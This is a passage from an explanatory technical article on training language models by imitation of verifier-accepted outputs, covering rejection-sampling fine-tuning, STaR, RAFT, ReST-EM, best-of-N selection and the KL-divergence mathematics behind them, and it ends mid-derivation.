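# Imitation Learning on Verifier-Selected Data: Fine-Tuning and Distillation

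## Training a model on outputs a verifier has accepted

In imitation learning on verifier-selected data, a language model called the generator produces many candidate outputs for a set of prompts, a verifier accepts some of them, and further training makes a model more likely to produce outputs like the accepted ones. The verifier is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an output, such as an answer key for mathematics, a test suite for computer programs, a proof checker, or another language model acting as judge. The generator may be the same model that is later trained, or a stronger one that serves as its teacher.

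The method is attractive mostly because it is cheaper than paying people to write worked solutions. A developer who has problems and their final answers can use a generator to write the solutions and a verifier to discard the bad ones. The method's value depends on how many bad solutions the verifier lets through and on what a model learns from all the accepted solutions.

### Language models, sampling and fine-tuning

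A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, put the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 at 128,000 distinct tokens. Given a prompt $x$, a model with weights $\theta$ assigns an output $y$ of $m$ tokens the probability

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j}),$$

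where $y_{<j}$ stands for all the output tokens before the $j$-th. To get each factor, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. After an unfinished sentence about the German capital, to borrow an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), "Berlin" should get the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. None of them gets zero, since an exponential is always positive.

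Sampling means drawing one token from this distribution, appending it to the text, computing the next distribution and repeating until a special end token is drawn. The same prompt can therefore yield different outputs. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. The software divides the scores by the temperature before the softmax, so a value below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and at a value near 0 the software nearly always draws the top one.

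Pre-training adjusts a model's weights to make a large body of existing text more probable. For Llama 3, that text came to more than 15 trillion tokens. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base Llama 3.1 405B model's completion of "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly begins with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention John McCain, a law on internet gambling and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example pairs a prompt with an output, and training adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability of every token in that output.

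### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Two closely related quantities measure how well a model $q$ imitates a target distribution $p$. The first is the cross-entropy,

$$H(p,q)=-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y),$$

the average negative log-probability that the model gives to outputs drawn from the target. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so in practice training averages over $N$ examples:

$$\hat{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}\log \pi_\theta\big(y^i_j\mid x^i,\,y^i_{<j}\big).$$

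The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Writing $\log q(y)$ as $\log p(y)-\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ inside the cross-entropy gives

$$H(p,q)=\underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)}_{H(p)}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

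The first term, the entropy of the target, does not depend on the model. When the target is fixed, lowering the cross-entropy is therefore the same as lowering the KL divergence, and Zeng and colleagues use this to describe SFT as imitation of whoever wrote the examples.

Suppose a model can produce only three outputs to a prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the verifier rejects C. Rescaling the probabilities of A and B to sum to 1 gives a target of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. The target's entropy is 0.6365 nats and the KL divergence from target to model is 0.2877 nats, so the cross-entropy, which is their sum, is 0.9242 nats. Training can remove only the KL divergence, so a model whose loss levels off well above zero may still match the target exactly.

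The KL divergence is not symmetric. The order above, which averages over the target's outputs, is called forward KL, and it penalizes a model for giving too little probability to outputs the target produces. Reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, averages over the model's own outputs, so it penalizes the model for producing outputs the target would not. In the example, reverse KL is infinite because the model still gives a quarter of its probability to C, and the target gives C none.

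### One school problem through the cycle

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems with worked solutions written by people. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so each person eats 6.

Suppose a generator samples four solutions to a problem about dividing 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies into 16 equal shares. The first multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, converts that to 96 cookies and divides by 16 to get 6. The second multiplies 24 cookies per batch by 4 and also divides 96 by 16. The third doesn't convert dozens to cookies, so it divides 8 by 16 and gets one half. The fourth adds the 4 batches to the 2 dozen and gets 6. A verifier that compares final answers with the key rejects only the third. The other three become selected data,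 meaning prompt-output pairs that the verifier accepted and that training will use. The generator's estimated pass rate on this problem, the probability that the verifier accepts a single sample, is three in four. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of all three accepted solutions, token by token, including the fourth, which is a false positive, a wrong output that the verifier accepts. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions in their own data also reached the right number by flawed reasoning.

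Training on only the final answers would not solve this problem. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer with no intermediate steps, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Much of what a model can learn is in those steps, which an answer key does not check.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, ran the full cycle on GSM8K and called it rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on the human solutions, which gave 35.9% accuracy on the test problems. They then sampled 100 solutions from that model for each of the 7,473 training problems at a temperature of 0.7. They discarded every solution with a wrong final answer or an equation that Python evaluated as false, and kept one of the remaining solutions for each distinct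 list of equations. On average, about 53 of the 100 samples per problem were correct, but only about 5 of those were distinct. They then fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on the human and selected solutions together, and accuracy rose to 41.7%.

The gain can be attributed only to the cycle as a whole. The second model trained on solutions that were filtered, but also more numerous and more varied for each problem, so comparing it with a model trained on human solutions alone doesn't show how much the filter contributed. Not every model improved, and the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA went from 54.6% to 54.5%. Its samples were correct far more often, nearly 89% of the time, but contained fewer than three distinct solutions per problem, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the training questions. The extra arithmetic check would not have caught the bad cookie solution,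 since 4 + 2 does equal 6.

### Kinds of verifier

Verifiers can be roughly classified by what they check and by whether they are programs or models. *Search, Verify and Feedback* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of "verifier engineering", distinguishes program-based verifiers, which apply fixed rules and always return the same verdict for the same output, from model-based ones, which adapt better to context but introduce uncertainty and often need training of their own.

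| What the verifier checks | By program | By model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | String match or symbolic comparison with an answer key | A language model that compares the answer with a reference |
| Each step | A proof checker such as Lean; an interpreter that evaluates each equation | A process reward model, trained to score single reasoning steps |
| Program behaviour | Unit tests; a check on the files or application state an agent leaves behind | A language model that ranks pieces of code |
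| Overall quality | Rules on format, length or forbidden words | A reward model trained on ratings; a judge with a scoring rubric |

Researchers often need several verifiers at once. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes experiments with exact string matching for one family of factual questions, a symbolic comparison program for mathematics, test cases for code, and a small Llama model as judge for trivia and medical questions. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the predicted answer, but the reasoning that led to the prediction was deliberately withheld. Like an answer key, a model-based verifier can therefore leave the reasoning steps unchecked.

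Even a simple check can produce false negatives, which are correct outputs that the verifier rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, point out that "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, but a string-matching program may reject one of them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, treat correctness as relative to the verifier, and ask anyone who releases selected data to also report the program that extracted the answers, the version of the verifier and its known failures. This seems right, because "correct" in a description of a data set usually means "accepted", and a verifier can accept incorrect outputs as well as reject correct ones.

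Verdicts also vary in form. Guan and colleagues list binary verdicts, scores, rankings and written criticism. Imitation uses little of the extra information in the last three. Its basic form needs only a yes or no for each output, so a developer with a scoring verifier keeps only the outputs that score above a threshold, or the best few for each prompt.

### Imitation, preferences, rewards and search

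Guan and colleagues divide methods for training on a verifier's results into imitation learning, preference learning and reinforcement learning. They write that imitation learning "typically uses high-quality data selected by verifiers" and trains on it with either a supervised objective, such as cross-entropy, or a distillation objective, such as KL divergence. Distillation here means training a student model to match a teacher's output probabilities or sampled outputs. The definition covers models that learn from their own accepted answers, with STaR the best-known example, and models that learn from a stronger model's accepted answers. The description "high-quality" is doubtful because the data's quality is only what the verifier was able to establish.

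Preference learning trains on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. For the cookie problem, a pair might consist of the solution that ends in 6 and the one that ends in one half. The usual method, direct preference optimisation, widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs, both measured relative to a reference model. The loss depends only on this gap, so the rejected text affects training, whereas plain imitation discards it beforehand.

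Reinforcement learning uses the verdict as a reward. The model samples outputs, the verifier scores them, the weights change, and the next samples come from the changed model. The line between this and imitation is thinner than the names suggest. In REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of the family, each sample pushes the weights along

$$r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

with $r$ the reward. If $r$ is 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for the rest, rejected samples contribute nothing and accepted ones push in the same direction as cross-entropy fine-tuning does. One difference is that REINFORCE draws fresh samples after each update, while fine-tuning may pass many times over a fixed set. Another comes in with newer algorithms such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the average reward of a group of samples. With three of four cookie solutions accepted, the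 average is 0.75, so each accepted solution counts for +0.25 and the rejected one for −0.75, before a further rescaling. Training then actively pushes the rejected text down.

A verifier can also improve answers without changing the generator's weights. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each test problem and returned the one that a trained verifier ranked highest, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. This method requires 100 samples for every new question, and the improvement disappears without the verifier. Imitation learning does this sampling only during training, in the hope that the trained model will produce on its first attempt the quality of answer that previously required selection.

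### Behaviour cloning and model compression

Behaviour cloning, the older of the method's two ancestors, comes from robotics. It records what an expert saw and did, then uses ordinary supervised learning to train a model to predict the action from the observation. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) traces the approach to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964 and by Chambers and Michie in 1969, and then to Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN of 1988, a neural network that learned to steer a vehicle from pairs of camera images and steering angles. According to *The Past and Present of Imitation Learning* (2020), half an hour of training matched what other groups at his university had needed months of hand-tuning to achieve. Behaviour cloning has a known weakness, which is that errors compound. A small steering mistake takes the car to a position the expert never visited, where the data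 offer no guidance and the next mistake is likely to be larger. DAgger, a remedy from 2011, alternates between letting the learner act and collecting the expert's corrections, though *A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics* (2016) mentions a block-stacking task on which plain cloning did just as well. In a language model, the observation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Pomerleau could trust his demonstrations because they came from a competent driver, but a generator may be wrong on half its attempts, so the only reason to trust the ones kept for training is that the verifier accepted them.

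Model compression supplied the other half, the idea of training one model on another's outputs. In 2006 Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil worked with large ensembles, collections of classifiers that vote. These were accurate but too big and slow for many uses, so they had an ensemble label a large quantity of artificial examples and trained a single small neural network on those labels. The network came close to the ensemble's accuracy at a fraction of its size. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues later named the approach distillation and trained the student to match the teacher's full probabilities. Compression in its original form has no verifier, so a student that matches the ensemble perfectly also reproduces its wrong labels.

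## What selection does to the model's distribution of answers

When model compression includes a verifier, the student imitates only the outputs that the verifier accepts, in the proportions in which the generator produces them. This target distribution has an exact form, so we can calculate how far selection moves a model and which problems drop out of the training data.

### The generator's distribution, conditioned on acceptance

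Let $V(x,y)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts output $y$ to prompt $x$ and 0 if it rejects it. The pass rate of the generator $\pi$ on that prompt is

$$p(x)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,V(x,y).$$

If a developer draws a great many samples and keeps every accepted one, each output's share of the selected data for that prompt approaches

$$\pi^{+}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,V(x,y)}{p(x)}.$$

This is the generator's distribution conditioned on acceptance. Rejected outputs get probability zero, and every accepted output becomes more likely by the same factor, $1/p(x)$. Because that factor is constant, the KL divergence from the generator to the target is easy to work out:

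$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{+}\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi^{+}(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi^{+}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{1}{p(x)}=-\log p(x).$$

A pass rate of one half gives 0.69 nats, and a pass rate of 0.01 gives 4.61.

If a generator solves a problem by method A with probability 0.20, solves it by method B with probability 0.05, and answers wrongly with probability 0.75, its pass rate is 0.25. Selection then raises the probability of A to 0.8 and of B to 0.2, and the KL divergence of the selected distribution from the original is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The probability of a correct answer rises from 0.25 to 1, but A is still four times as likely as B. A pass-fail verdict can't change those odds, because both methods pass. The odds would be the same even if B were the more general method, or if A were a flawed method that happened to reach the right number.

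The conditioned target is also the smallest change that removes all rejected outputs. For any distribution $r$ that produces only accepted outputs,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,\pi)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,\pi^{+})-\log p(x),$$

and the first term on the right is zero only when $r$ equals $\pi^{+}$. Splitting the probability evenly between A and B, for example, would give a KL divergence of ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

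Selection is closely related to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, in nats, from the starting model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the known solution, which is proportional to $\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With a reward of 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for the rest, this multiplies the odds of acceptance by $e^{1/\beta}$ and again leaves the odds between A and B unchanged. At $\beta=0.5$, the probability of a correct answer in the example rises to 0.71. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the solution approaches $\pi^{+}$.

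### Verifiers that give scores

When the verifier gives scores, a common selection rule is best-of-N, which draws N outputs for each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for Llama 3, Meta typically drew 10 to 30 outputs per prompt and used a reward model to select the best.

Lambert's book chapter *Rejection Sampling* compares best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring output for each prompt, with ranking all prompt-output pairs in one list and keeping the top ones. In its example with five prompts and four outputs each, the single list keeps two outputs for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best score was only 0.6. A single list therefore favours prompts on which the reward model gives high scores, whether or not those scores are comparable between prompts.

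Beirami and colleagues derive the distribution that best-of-N produces when no two outputs share a score. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^{-}(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns $y$ when all N samples score no higher than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$ itself, so

$$\pi^{(N)}(y)=F(y)^N-F^{-}(y)^N.$$

The KL divergence from the generator to the best-of-N distribution is at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$. Many earlier papers had stated this formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-N then returns the worse output with probability $1/2^N$, and the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate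 when each output is so unlikely that N samples almost never contain a repeat, which is often the case for long texts with finely graded scores. With pass-fail scores it can be far too high, because the scores sort outputs into only two groups.

The following table applies several selection rules to the problem with methods A and B.

| Selection rule | A | B | Wrong | KL from generator (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
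| None | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Keep every accepted output | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Best of 8, score 1 or 0, ties broken at random | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Best of 8, B scores above A | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| Keep one output per correct method, if both appear | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.61 |

For N = 8 the bound is 1.20 nats, above both best-of-8 values. The table also shows how best-of-N differs from a pass-fail filter. Best-of-N returns an answer for every prompt, even when all the samples are wrong. With N = 8 this happens one time in ten, and a filter would return nothing in those cases. Best-of-N also changes the odds between correct methods whenever their scores differ. If B scores slightly higher and N = 100, B's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.99. A small and possibly accidental bias in the reward model, perhaps related to length or tone, can therefore dominate the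 selected data.

Larger values of N bring diminishing returns. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) shows that for a bounded reward, the expected gain from choosing the best of N answers grows no faster than the square root of log N. In its experiments, training on the best of 8, 16 and 32 answers gave average rewards of 2.18, 2.25 and 2.33, up from 0.77 before this training.

### From expert iteration to ReST-EM

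Expert iteration comes from board games and is the oldest of the five best-known versions of this training cycle. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) used it for Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite edges of the board. The current neural network, called the apprentice, plays against itself to produce positions. A tree search, called the expert, simulates thousands of continuations from each position and chooses a move. A new apprentice then learns to predict the expert's choices, and its predictions make the expert stronger by guiding the next search towards promising moves. The final player beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

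The training target affected the apprentice's strength. One apprentice learned only the move that the search chose, and another learned the share of simulations that the search gave to each move. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, a rating system for game players. The later methods condition on acceptance, whereas expert iteration uses search to construct better moves than the network would have played, so the search can give a high probability to a move that the network rated poorly.

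Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, replaced the search with an answer key. They started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and repeated four steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it reason through each training question once.
2. Keep the reasoning that ends in the correct answer.
3. For each question it missed, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and try again. Keep any reasoning that now reaches the answer, but delete the hint from the training example.
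4. Fine-tune the original pre-trained model on everything kept, and use the result in the next round.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, STaR reached 72.5%. GPT-J fine-tuned on the answers alone reached 60.0%, and a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger than GPT-J reached 73.0%. On the school problems in GSM8K, STaR reached only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for training on answers alone.

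STaR used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, so it never sampled from the whole distribution. Suppose the wrong answers in the example above are all different, which makes A the most likely output. A procedure that returned the most likely output would always produce A and never B. If one particular wrong answer had probability 0.3, the same procedure would return it every time and the problem would yield no data.

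When Yuan and colleagues ran rejection-sampling fine-tuning on GSM8K, they drew many varied samples per problem instead of one, which brought the method closer to the conditioned target. The gain described earlier came from one pass through the cycle.

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) applies best-of-N to open-ended conversation. In each round, Dong and colleagues drew 2,048 prompts, sampled up to 32 answers to each, kept the answer that a reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the current model on those answers. The average reward rose from 0.772 to 2.294, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 2.077. The same reward model selected the training data and measured the result, so the higher score alone is weak evidence of better answers. Human judgments on 100 test prompts offer some support. Judges preferred RAFT's answer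 66 times and one PPO model's answer 14 times. Against a second PPO model, they preferred RAFT's answer 44 times and the PPO model's 32 times.

RAFT also works with pass-fail verdicts. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, sampled four solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, kept the correct ones and trained on them over many rounds. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 52.3%. GRPO, which also learns from rejected samples, reached 56.3%, and a version of RAFT that corrected for samples from slightly outdated weights reached 56.1%. Discarding the rejected samples therefore lowered final accuracy only slightly, but it made the variety of the model's outputs fall quickly.

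In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tested the ReST-EM method on Google's PaLM 2 models. They drew 32 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 programs for each problem in the coding set APPS. They kept the solutions that matched an answer key or passed a test suite, trained the original model on them, and used the trained model to generate the next batch. The largest model reached 41.9% on MATH after three rounds. For a fairer comparison with human data, they took about 5,000 MATH questions and trained one model on one human solution to each and another on one accepted solution that the model had written itself. The model's own solutions gave better results, possibly because they were closer to what it would normally write.

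### The expectation-maximisation reading

The "EM" in ReST-EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a method from 1977 for fitting a statistical model when part of the data is hidden. It alternates between estimating the hidden part with the current model and refitting the model to that estimate. Here the hidden part is the accepted output, and the quantity to increase is the logarithm of the pass rate. The identity for $r$ above implies that, for any distribution $q$ over accepted outputs,

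$$\log p_\theta(x)\;\ge\;-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

with equality when $q$ is the conditioned target of the current model.

The expectation step sets $q$ to that target, which in practice means sampling and filtering. The maximisation step holds $q$ fixed and changes the weights to reduce the divergence, which is cross-entropy fine-tuning on the selected data. Writing "old" and "new" for the model before and after fine-tuning gives

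$$\log p_{\text{new}}\;\ge\;-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\;=\;\log p_{\text{old}}.$$

If both steps were exact, the average log pass rate over the training prompts could therefore never fall. Real runs lack this guarantee because they draw a limited number of samples and fit them imperfectly. The argument also covers only the training prompts and only what the verifier accepts.

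Singh and colleagues use this reading to compare the five methods. Expert iteration uses a search procedure in the expectation step, while STaR uses greedy decoding. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning performs each step once, and RAFT performs both on small batches of prompts. STaR and ReST-EM fine-tune the original model in every round, while RAFT fine-tunes the latest one. Singh and colleagues tried both starting points on programming problems. Accuracy on APPS was similar, but starting from the original model gave clearly better results on HumanEval, a coding test not used in training.

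Repeating the cycle can help because the first fit is imperfect. A model that matched the conditioned target perfectly would produce only accepted outputs, so filtering them again would change nothing. Further rounds can also help because a model that has improved on some problems may begin to solve others that had contributed no training data.

### How hard problems drop out of the data

The conditioned target assumes unlimited sampling. With $k$ samples, the probability that a prompt yields any accepted output is

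$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With 8 samples, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 yields at least one accepted output 99.6% of the time, while a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 does so only about 8% of the time. The harder prompt would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of at least one accepted output. When Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR on GSM8K without hints, only 25% of the training problems supplied data. Even with 32 samples per problem and a much stronger model, Singh and colleagues had accepted solutions for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 training problems in MATH.

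Easy prompts also supply more examples than hard ones. Under the expectation-maximisation argument, every prompt has equal weight because the conditioned target sums to 1 for each. But if a developer pools all accepted outputs, a prompt's expected weight is proportional to its pass rate, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 counts 90 times as much as one with a pass rate of 0.01. Most of the training then goes to problems the generator could already solve. In ReST-EM, the largest gains came on questions the base model had answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time, although harder questions also improved.

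Capping the number of outputs kept per prompt partly corrects the imbalance. Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 solutions to each problem. The cap reduces the weight of easy problems, but a problem with no accepted solution still contributes no training examples.

Removing duplicates is another way to limit the influence of easy problems, but it also changes the target. In the example, keeping one solution per method shifts the odds between A and B from 4:1 to 1:1. Yuan and colleagues found that removing duplicates gave similar accuracy to keeping every correct sample, slightly better for three of four models, with much less training. In their experiments with LLaMA-7B, going from 25 to 100 samples per problem raised the number of distinct solutions only from 2.9 to 5.3. Drawing 100 samples from each of four different models gave 12.8 distinct solutions, and LLaMA-7B reached 49.3% when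 trained on pooled samples of this kind. Other models can apparently supply solutions that a single model would rarely find.

A developer can also spend more samples on hard prompts. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) replaces the fixed number of samples per prompt with a budget that changes during training, and reports that the same scheduling also improves PPO, REINFORCE and GRPO. Extra samples have a price besides computing time. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, consider an answer that appears only once in N attempts. To give correct answers to that prompt with probability $\eta$, the updated model must move away from the old one by a KL divergence of at least roughly

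$$\eta\log N-H(\eta),$$

where $H(\eta)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $\eta$. For $\eta=1$ this is $\log N$, the same as $-\log p$ for a pass rate of $1/N$. Rare accepted answers are also more often wrong. When human experts checked accepted answers, the share of false positives was 28% for problems that needed two attempts and 49% for those that needed five to eight.

Hints address the problem directly, since a model that is given the answer can much more easily write reasoning that leads to it. They raised STaR's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%, but on GSM8K only from 10.1% to 10.7%, where hinted solutions covered 0.5% of the training problems. Adding the answer to the prompt differs from conditioning on it. Conditioning keeps the reasoning that the model might have written unaided, in the original proportions, whereas a hinted model can write a justification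 that it would almost never have produced without the hint. Singh and colleagues left hints out of ReST-EM because, in preliminary experiments, hints produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had found a similar fault when they instead sampled more often at a higher temperature, which led to worse models than STaR without hints.

Rao and colleagues add a check that could make hints safer. They show the model its own failed attempt and the correct answer, and ask it to correct the reasoning. They then delete the final answer from the corrected text and have the model finish from the remaining steps alone. They keep the correction only if the model reaches the right answer again. They use the result for preference learning, but the check would work equally well for imitation. The check can miss errors, since reasoning that contains a mistake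 can still reliably lead a model to the right answer.

### DeepSeek-R1 and later practice

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model in four stages, the third of which used selection. The developers first fine-tuned a pre-trained model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with mostly rule-based rewards. Next they sampled outputs, selected among them and fine-tuned again. They finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and harmlessness. Lambert considers the report the clearest public account of how a developer trained such a model.

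According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the selected data consisted of about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others on writing, role-playing and general tasks. The survey *DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the company took the reasoning samples from the outputs of the model that had just finished reinforcement learning. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, filtered the samples that rules could not check. The reasoning data was therefore filtered partly by a program and partly by a model, which are likely to make different errors.

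Benchmark scores changed unevenly after this stage. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 74.0% to 78.1%, but accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark went from 95.9% to 95.4%. The score on a code-editing test rose much more, from 25.6% to 44.8%, while the score on a Chinese examination benchmark fell from 91.9% to 86.4%. Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement in code editing, and a smaller one in general writing, to the wider range of tasks in the data. That explanation is plausible, since the preceding stage had already trained the model heavily on mathematics. These scores do not isolate the effect of filtering, because the subject mix changed at the same time.

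Selection also has a practical advantage when verification is slow, because a developer can run the tests once, store the accepted outputs and train on them afterwards. Slow evaluation led Guo and colleagues to apply little reinforcement learning to software engineering, and they proposed rejection sampling as one remedy for later versions of their model.

Developers now publish less about how they select data. Lambert calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in preference fine-tuning. Rao and colleagues, some of whom work at Huawei, describe drawing 8 or 16 samples per prompt as the industry standard in 2026 for repeated rounds of preference learning. Their method draws two, adds a correction when both fail, and matched or exceeded the 16-sample version with about a fifth of the computation. To test a selection stage, Lambert recommends training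 a second model on the same number of outputs chosen at random. If the model trained on selected outputs does no better, either the verifier does not separate good outputs from bad ones or the samples differ too little for the choice to matter.

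## Fine-tuning with cross-entropy: what the loss rewards and what it ignores

After selection, a developer usually fine-tunes on the accepted outputs with cross-entropy. This step doesn't use the verifier. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the accepted text. It treats all other outputs alike, including those the verifier rejected and those it would have accepted but never saw.

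### The loss on one token

The loss on an accepted output $y$ of $m$ tokens is the sum of $-\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$ over those tokens. Let $z_v$ be the score that the model computes for token $v$ before the softmax. Differentiating one term of the sum gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})\Big]=\pi_\theta(v\mid x,\,y_{<j})-\mathbf{1}[v=y_j],$$

where the last term is 1 for the accepted token and 0 for all others. Gradient descent moves the scores the opposite way. It raises the accepted token's score in proportion to the probability that this token still lacks, and lowers every other score in proportion to that token's current probability.

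Suppose an accepted solution to the cookie problem continues with "96". The model gives "96" a probability of 0.5, "ninety-six" 0.3 and "48" 0.2, and each is a single token. The update lowers the score of "ninety-six" more than the score of "48", because the model gave "ninety-six" a higher probability. The gradient doesn't take into account that "ninety-six" is correct and "48" is wrong. The loss also gives no extra weight to the tokens that determine correctness. A choice between "so" and "therefore" has the same weight as the final number.

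The loss, averaged over many accepted outputs to one prompt, approaches the cross-entropy between the conditioned target $\pi^{+}$ and the model. The target is fixed, so minimizing cross-entropy on selected data minimizes the forward KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{+}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives the same result for graded rewards, where the target weights each output by its reward.

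A low divergence guarantees a high pass rate. The inequality behind expectation-maximisation implies that the trained model's pass rate is at least $e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{+}\|\pi_\theta)}$, so a model within 0.1 nats of the target passes at least 90% of the time. A model can also have a high pass rate and still be far from the target, as the earlier problem with methods A and B shows.

| Model | A | B | Wrong | Pass rate | KL from target (nats) |
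|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Partial imitation | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Close imitation | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Exact imitation | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nearly always A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 |

The model that nearly always uses method A never makes a mistake, yet it has the same loss as one that is wrong 35% of the time. The loss penalizes the first model only for using method B less often than the generator did. A model that used only A would have an infinite loss.

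### Fresh samples and the gradient of the pass rate

Cross-entropy fine-tuning is also a form of reinforcement learning, and the connection is exact when the samples come from the current model. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be that model's pass rate. Because $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$,

$$\nabla p_\theta(x)=\sum_y V(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[V(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

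To estimate the right-hand side, a developer samples from the model, discards the rejected outputs and takes one fine-tuning step on all the accepted ones. On average, that step follows the gradient of the pass rate.

Giving each prompt the same total weight changes the objective. The developer then averages over the accepted outputs only, which divides the gradient by the pass rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta^{+}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\frac{\nabla p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)}=\nabla\log p_\theta(x).$$

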